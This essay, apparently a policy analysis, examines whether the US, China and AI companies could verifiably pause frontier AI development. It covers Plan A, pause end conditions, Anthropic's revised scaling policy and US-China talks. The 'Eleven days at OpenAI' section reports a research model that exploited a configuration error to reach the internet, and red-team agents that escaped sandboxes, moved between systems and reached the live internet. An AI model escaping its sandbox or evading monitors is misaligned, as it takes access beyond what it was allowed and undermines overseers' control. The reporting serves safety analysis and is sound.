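Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the most elaborate attempt to make retaliation credible. *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to control new chips jointly, trace existing ones and move almost all of them into data centres that both can audit. They raise a shared limit on AI abilities in steps, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

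The plan's designers estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, according to *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario. That is far longer than any window in the table above, partly because Gan's follower cheats with its entire programme, which would be very hard to hide in audited data centres. With 1.5 per cent of the compute, a secret project's own research would run at about an eighth of the speed, and by the simplest version of Gan's formula it would take roughly twice as long to catch up. The project would also struggle to obtain new chips, so its catch-up time would shrink more slowly. The decade is still the planners' own estimate, and it depends on the secret project not finding much better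 algorithms.

An open breach worries critics more. Plan A lets the two countries keep building chips while it holds back research on algorithms, so a government that seized its own data centres could advance extremely fast. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this could set off a fast *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems design better successors, that would not have happened without the plan. In the discussion after the scenario's release, one of its contributors preferred to restrict chips heavily and let algorithms improve, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years.

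The designers propose to answer a breach through Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If China detected an American breach, it would stop the messages and destroy the American data centres. The United States could do the same if China breached the pause.

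Withholding a message is the most credible response in any of these proposals. It takes little effort, it can begin at once, and the government can reverse it if the alarm proves false. However, a state with physical possession of the chips might find a way around the lock. The backup would then be to destroy the buildings, which is less likely to start a war if they are in a third country than if they are in Shanghai or Virginia. Forethought points out that neither measure works unless the other side detects the violation quickly and reliably.

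Both governments would first have to agree to make themselves this vulnerable. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A assumes the United States can command industry as China does and China will be as open to audits as the United States, and that it leaves the commitment problem unsolved. This objection is overstated for the period after the data centres have moved, because a country whose chips depend on its rival's messages has much less to gain from cheating. It is more convincing for the years before, when each country must move its most valuable machines within its rival's reach and trust the other to do so at the same pace.

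### When a pause should end

Supporters of a pause disagree about how long it should last. The MIRI agreement would continue until superintelligence can be developed safely, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead as a result. Plan A is meant to finish within a decade or two because its designers expect any deal to decay. Astral Codex Ten cites the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow, which lasted a few decades and then lapsed. Better chips and algorithms would also make secret training steadily harder to find.

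Past treaties are little help in deciding when the danger has passed. Finke examined eight agreements on arms and the environment, and none included conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. Most of their exit clauses cover states that want to leave early.

A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it isn't tied to safety, and companies would spend the last months preparing to resume development as fast as possible. A record free of AI accidents would be weak evidence of safety, because the models permitted during a pause may be harmless even if stronger ones are dangerous. Someone who wanted to prolong the pause could also deliberately cause an accident. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might weigh unemployment, misuse and loss of control differently from the council and resent being bound by its decision.

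Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the pause by two years or let it lapse. He leaves the conditions until later because nobody can yet say what evidence of safety would be sufficient, and research during the pause might make that clearer. But governments would then have to sign without knowing the conditions for relaxing the limits.

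Finke does not discuss one advantage of an end date, which is that a country that cheats cannot win if the pause ends before it catches up. In Gan's example, a pause of less than twelve months would therefore protect the leader even if inspectors found nothing, but a pause that short would also leave more of the danger in place. Gan's simulations give an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race, 27 per cent after a 12-month mutual pause, 7 per cent after 24 months and 2.3 per cent after 36. These figures assume that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chance after a 24-month pause is 79 per cent. A companion paper by Gan, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), finds the same conflict in an example where safety research would need 35.5 months to bring the risk below a chosen ceiling, while the leader can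 pause for at most 12.

Finke would also let a country withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He has in mind an outside country suddenly catching up with the signatories, and he bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a large data centre so far. The clause could also help a signatory that wanted to cheat. Two years into Gan's pause, the follower needs 5.74 months to catch up. If it gave notice and secretly began training on the same day, it would be four months into catching up before the leader was free to restart, unless inspectors caught it first. Negotiators could prevent this by releasing both sides as soon as either gave notice, but then every notice would start a race.

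## Whether companies and governments have been able to pause

By early December 2026, the United States and China had not announced a pause in AI training. But during the year some companies stopped work on advanced models, and companies and governments explained what they would and would not give up.

When a company stops because its own systems are unsafe, that is weak evidence that rivals can pause together. The company doesn't need its rivals to stop, and it can start again as soon as it has fixed the fault. In a mutual withdrawal, each company or country will stop only if others do, so it has to worry about exposure, monitoring and broken promises.

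### Anthropic drops a pledge

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy set levels of AI capability and the protections each level required. Under the original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the protections were not ready in time.

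Anthropic dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

People disagree about how firm the pledge ever was. An insider who had pushed for the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions of the policy had said that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The insider also conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had irrevocably bound itself. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a critic recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

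This is a simple case of the commitment problem. Anthropic had made the promise to itself and the public, and no regulator or rival could penalise it for changing its mind. Only its reputation suffered, and the next pledge of this kind will probably reassure people less.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives the fullest statement of the company's reasoning. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In the terms used for Siachen, Anthropic thinks pausing alone (S) is worse than racing (R), for the world as well as for itself.

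A company that just wanted to keep selling better models could make the same argument, so the argument is weak evidence of motive. The timing is more informative. Anthropic wrote in July that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which suggests that it gave up the pledge before keeping it had caused the company to fall behind anyone.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced the pledge with commitments that depend on what its competitors do. These commitments concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress by automating research.

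1. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
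3. If one competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first two commitments cover cases in which Anthropic risks little by stopping, because either no competitor is close enough to overtake it or every close competitor is being careful too. Neither covers the case in which a reckless competitor is nearly level with Anthropic, which is when companies would skimp most on safety, according to the race models. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not promise to.

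The first commitment would also expire just as stopping began to threaten the company's lead. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If a company had a similar lead and counted anything over three months as significant, it would have to resume well before the year was over, whether or not it had solved its safety problems.

The second commitment applies only if every relevant competitor shows that its precautions are adequate. If, for example, there were five competitors and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of showing this, all five would succeed only 33 per cent of the time. Anthropic admits that it often will not have enough information to know whether a commitment applies, so better verification between companies would make its promises more useful even if no government signed an agreement.

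Anthropic also decides when the conditions have been met, and it can change them. In July it clarified that it would not treat the research threshold as crossed if AI tools only kept overall progress steady while other sources of progress slowed. That is a reasonable reading of a threshold meant to detect acceleration, but it shows how much such a promise depends on how the company defines its terms. Anthropic's board can approve further changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company.

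### Eleven days at OpenAI

In September 2026 a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI had been reviewing its models' activity since July, when its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and resumed reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

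NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the model's escape to 2 September. An 11-day pause that ended on 1 October would have begun around 20 September, so either OpenAI took more than two weeks to react or the date is wrong.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network and barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models. It said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet without being detected by its monitors.

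Outsiders could check some of this. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Their work is better evidence about OpenAI's security than the company's own account. Checking that no training run had continued during the 11 days would have required different evidence, such as logs of chip activity. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, so a rival relying on that announcement would have learned of it about three weeks late.

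The halt shows that a leading company will interrupt training when it loses control of a model, even in a competitive market. But OpenAI risked little by stopping for eleven days, which is 3 per cent of the year that the follower in Gan's model would need to catch up. The repairs also made OpenAI's later training safer, and it could end the pause without knowing anything about its competitors.

For the same reasons, a rival could not infer much about OpenAI's intentions. A company determined to win whatever the consequences would also stop for a few days to keep its models from attacking outsiders, because such attacks bring investigations and lawsuits. By Kydd's reasoning, the step required too little sacrifice to distinguish a cautious company from a ruthless one. A six-month halt would have been much better evidence, though any company would have found it much harder to justify to its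 investors.

### Asking Washington to slow everyone down

On 28 July 2026, a group of 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

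The letter did not call for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises its argument as being that no company or country can slow things down alone. The day after the letter appeared, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma.

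The signatories' request fits an assurance game better, because people who mainly want evidence that others are slowing down imply that they would slow down too if they had it. However, employees do not control what their companies do, and a chief executive risks very little by signing a letter. A company would give stronger evidence that it is willing to slow down by paying for the tools, or by letting competitors' inspectors test them on a working data centre.

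### Why companies cannot simply agree

Companies might try to coordinate a pause without waiting for a government. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain research and notify the other developers, who would also pause. This mutual withdrawal would remove most of the risk of being overtaken, provided that every company capable of overtaking the others took part.

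Competition law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to pause together. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement to restrict output without asking whether it had a good purpose. European law contains a similar ban. A joint promise to delay better models could look like an agreement to restrict output, even if the companies feared what those models might do.

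Safety is not a reliable defence either. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied, in effect, that Congress had already chosen competition, and that anyone who wanted an exception had to ask Congress.

Companies have more freedom to do joint safety research and agree on technical standards, which courts judge by their overall effect on competition. Each company may also decide on its own to stop. Anthropic's conditional commitments are easier to defend than a contract because Anthropic watches its competitors and then decides for itself. But a joint promise with dates, limits and penalties would reduce exposure most, and it is the kind of agreement the law restricts most. How a court would treat a pause in AI training is uncertain,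 and that uncertainty alone may be enough to deter a company's lawyers.

A government can remove the obstacle by passing an exemption or by imposing the same limit on everyone. American law also protects companies that lobby together for legislation, so the letter's signatories took less legal risk by addressing the federal government than they would have by making a deal among themselves.

The US government showed in 2026 that it could force AI companies to limit access to their models. Fortune reports that Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. These measures left both companies free to train new models and did not bind Chinese companies. They are still better evidence of enforcement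 than any voluntary pledge, because the government imposed them on two competitors.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Before President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed regular talks on AI. After the summit, both governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for all AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

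On 11 November Bessent said he hoped to use the coming summit in Shenzhen to build the warning channel and exchange standards for testing large models, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions.

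| | What the two sides said they would do | Limit on training | How anyone could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI dialogue (September)** | Exchange views on risks and benefits | None | No commitment to check |
| **Incident channel (September)** | Warn each other of AI incidents | None | No announced procedure |
| **Military crisis memorandum (September)** | Improve communication and prevent accidents | None | Still under negotiation in November |
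| **Human control (November, by Bessent's account)** | Keep humans involved in major military decisions | None | No announced procedure |

War on the Rocks (2026) classifies the September steps as confidence-building measures, voluntary arrangements that help rivals avoid misunderstandings. The steps would not slow AI development or change the balance of power, but a warning channel could still be useful. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, a prompt call might keep Beijing from treating the attack as an act of the US government.

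The Cold War offers some encouragement. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and agreed in 1987 to create permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk. But that agreement came 24 years after the hotline, while the response windows in Gan's model are at most twelve months. Such measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement of this type.

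The AI channel is far less developed. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A government that received a warning would have to decide whether to believe it, and one that had caused an incident might prefer not to report it.

### Human control without a text

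The November understanding is weaker than Bessent's description suggests. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the two governments did not include it in any written statement after the talks. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, adds that the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding would extend this to a wider range of military actions, but only the American side has described that extension.

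Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would have to decide which actions are "major", and whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on an AI system's recommendations. An officer who approved every recommendation within seconds would comply with the wording of the understanding, but the AI system would in effect be making the decisions.

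An outside observer could hardly tell whether a person or a program chose a drone's target, because the drone looks the same either way. This kind of difficulty puts military AI in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone. The two leaders may have found this promise easy to make because neither army wants to lose control of its own weapons. If so, each side would keep the promise in its own interest, and we would learn little about whether they could give up something they wanted.

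Competition over AI continued throughout these talks. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An editorial in the state-run China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), had already accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting exports to China.

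UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the American and Chinese governments confirmed their next AI dialogue for 27 November. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States was seeking "strategic stability" and not the "strangulation of China", but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) adds that Trump and Xi were due to meet within days, for the fourth time that year. Work on the military memorandum had been slow, partly because American officials disagreed about it. If the two governments struggle to finish an agreement on avoiding accidents, an agreement limiting their most valuable technology will probably take much longer.

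### Afraid to stop, or unwilling?

One reading of these events is that governments and companies would like to slow down but don't, because each fears what would happen if it stopped and the others did not. Another is that governments do not want a pause and would refuse one even if they were sure everyone would comply. Better verification would help if the first reading is right, but would change little if governments do not want a pause.

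Many American statements could come from a government that is terrified of coming second or from one that is eager to come first. Bessent told CNBC that the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead". Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump as saying again that "whoever wins SI wins".

Other remarks distinguish the two readings better. Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to continue at the frontier. That is an argument from exposure, because it would be much weaker if Chinese laboratories verifiably stopped too. Trump said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A pause would have that cost even if China kept every promise. At the summit in Shenzhen he also opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he added, "we have to watch it".

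Trump's objections suggest that he is unwilling to accept a limit, at least one strict enough to stop the largest training runs. But he made them in public and may be bargaining, since a president who privately wanted a pause might say the same things to avoid seeming eager. Still, a government that wanted a pause and hesitated only out of distrust would have reason to invest in ways to check on its rival, but the talks announced so far are about warnings and testing standards instead.

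There is less evidence about China. War on the Rocks notes that its latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, which sounds ambitious. China is also behind and may resist a freeze because that would make its inferiority permanent, as the Soviet Union may have done in 1964. China Daily's complaint about export controls suggests that Beijing might want chips in return for restraint, in which case the dispute would be over the terms of a pause. However, an editorial is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would accept in private.

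For companies, the exposure reading has more support. Anthropic has written that it would delay mostly in circumstances where doing so would not let a careless competitor overtake it. The letter's signatories asked for tools that would apply to everyone. But a company that did not want to stop could safely promise to stop under conditions it expected never to be met, and large companies may welcome rules that smaller competitors would find harder to follow.

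Politicians and companies could also change their minds. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might be unable to control a superintelligence and saying that researchers needed to leave the "default path". Representative Yassamin Ansari shared it and called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development. If such views spread, a government that now prefers racing might come to prefer a mutual pause, and exposure would then become the main obstacle.

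### An offer that would tell them apart

The most direct test would be for one government to offer the other a verified pause. An offer without verification would reveal little, because a government that feared the other and one that did not want to pause would both refuse it.

Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks a government is equally likely to be frightened or unwilling. A frightened government would refuse an unverified pause 90 per cent of the time, and an unwilling one 99 per cent. After a refusal, the observer should put the chance that the government is unwilling at 52 per cent, barely above the original 50. Now suppose the offer includes inspections and a fast response to any breach, which lower the refusal rate to 30 per cent for a frightened government and 95 per cent for an unwilling one. A refusal would then put the chance that the government is unwilling at 76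 per cent, and an acceptance would put the chance that it was frightened at 93 per cent.

The offer would have to avoid giving a government reasons to refuse other than unwillingness to pause. A government might turn down inspectors to protect its secrets, so the checks should reveal as little as possible, for example by confirming only that certain chips are switched off. It might also refuse one version in the hope of better terms. If it turned down several versions, including some that clearly favoured it, unwillingness would become the more likely explanation.

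An offer to freeze both countries' models at their present level would be better evidence of wanting to end the race if it came from China, because China would be offering to stay behind. The United States would keep its lead under such a freeze, so if it made the offer and China refused, the refusal might only show that China disliked being second. If the United States refused a Chinese offer, it would be hard to argue that it did so because the freeze would leave it vulnerable, provided that the checks worked and it could restart in time.

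An offer can also be a bluff, as some American demands for inspections were during the Cold War, and the other side can expose it by accepting. A government's offer of an AI pause would therefore be most informative if that government had already opened one of its data centres to the proposed checks.

As a smaller test, Washington could now fund the tools that the letter's signatories asked for, and the two governments could put joint trials of them on the agenda of their AI dialogue. Neither would have to stop training or admit inspectors to a working laboratory. A government that feared exposure would gain a way to reduce it. A government that refused even this would probably have reasons other than fear of exposure, possibly including a fear that working tools would increase the pressure to sign an agreement.

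Anthropic's second commitment contains a similar test for companies. If its competitors made strong public arguments that their most advanced models were safe, and Anthropic kept training without matching their precautions, fear of reckless rivals could no longer explain its choice. Applying this test would require someone to compare the companies' precautions. Anthropic plans to have outside experts review its risk reports, but they could make that comparison only if its competitors also opened their work to review.
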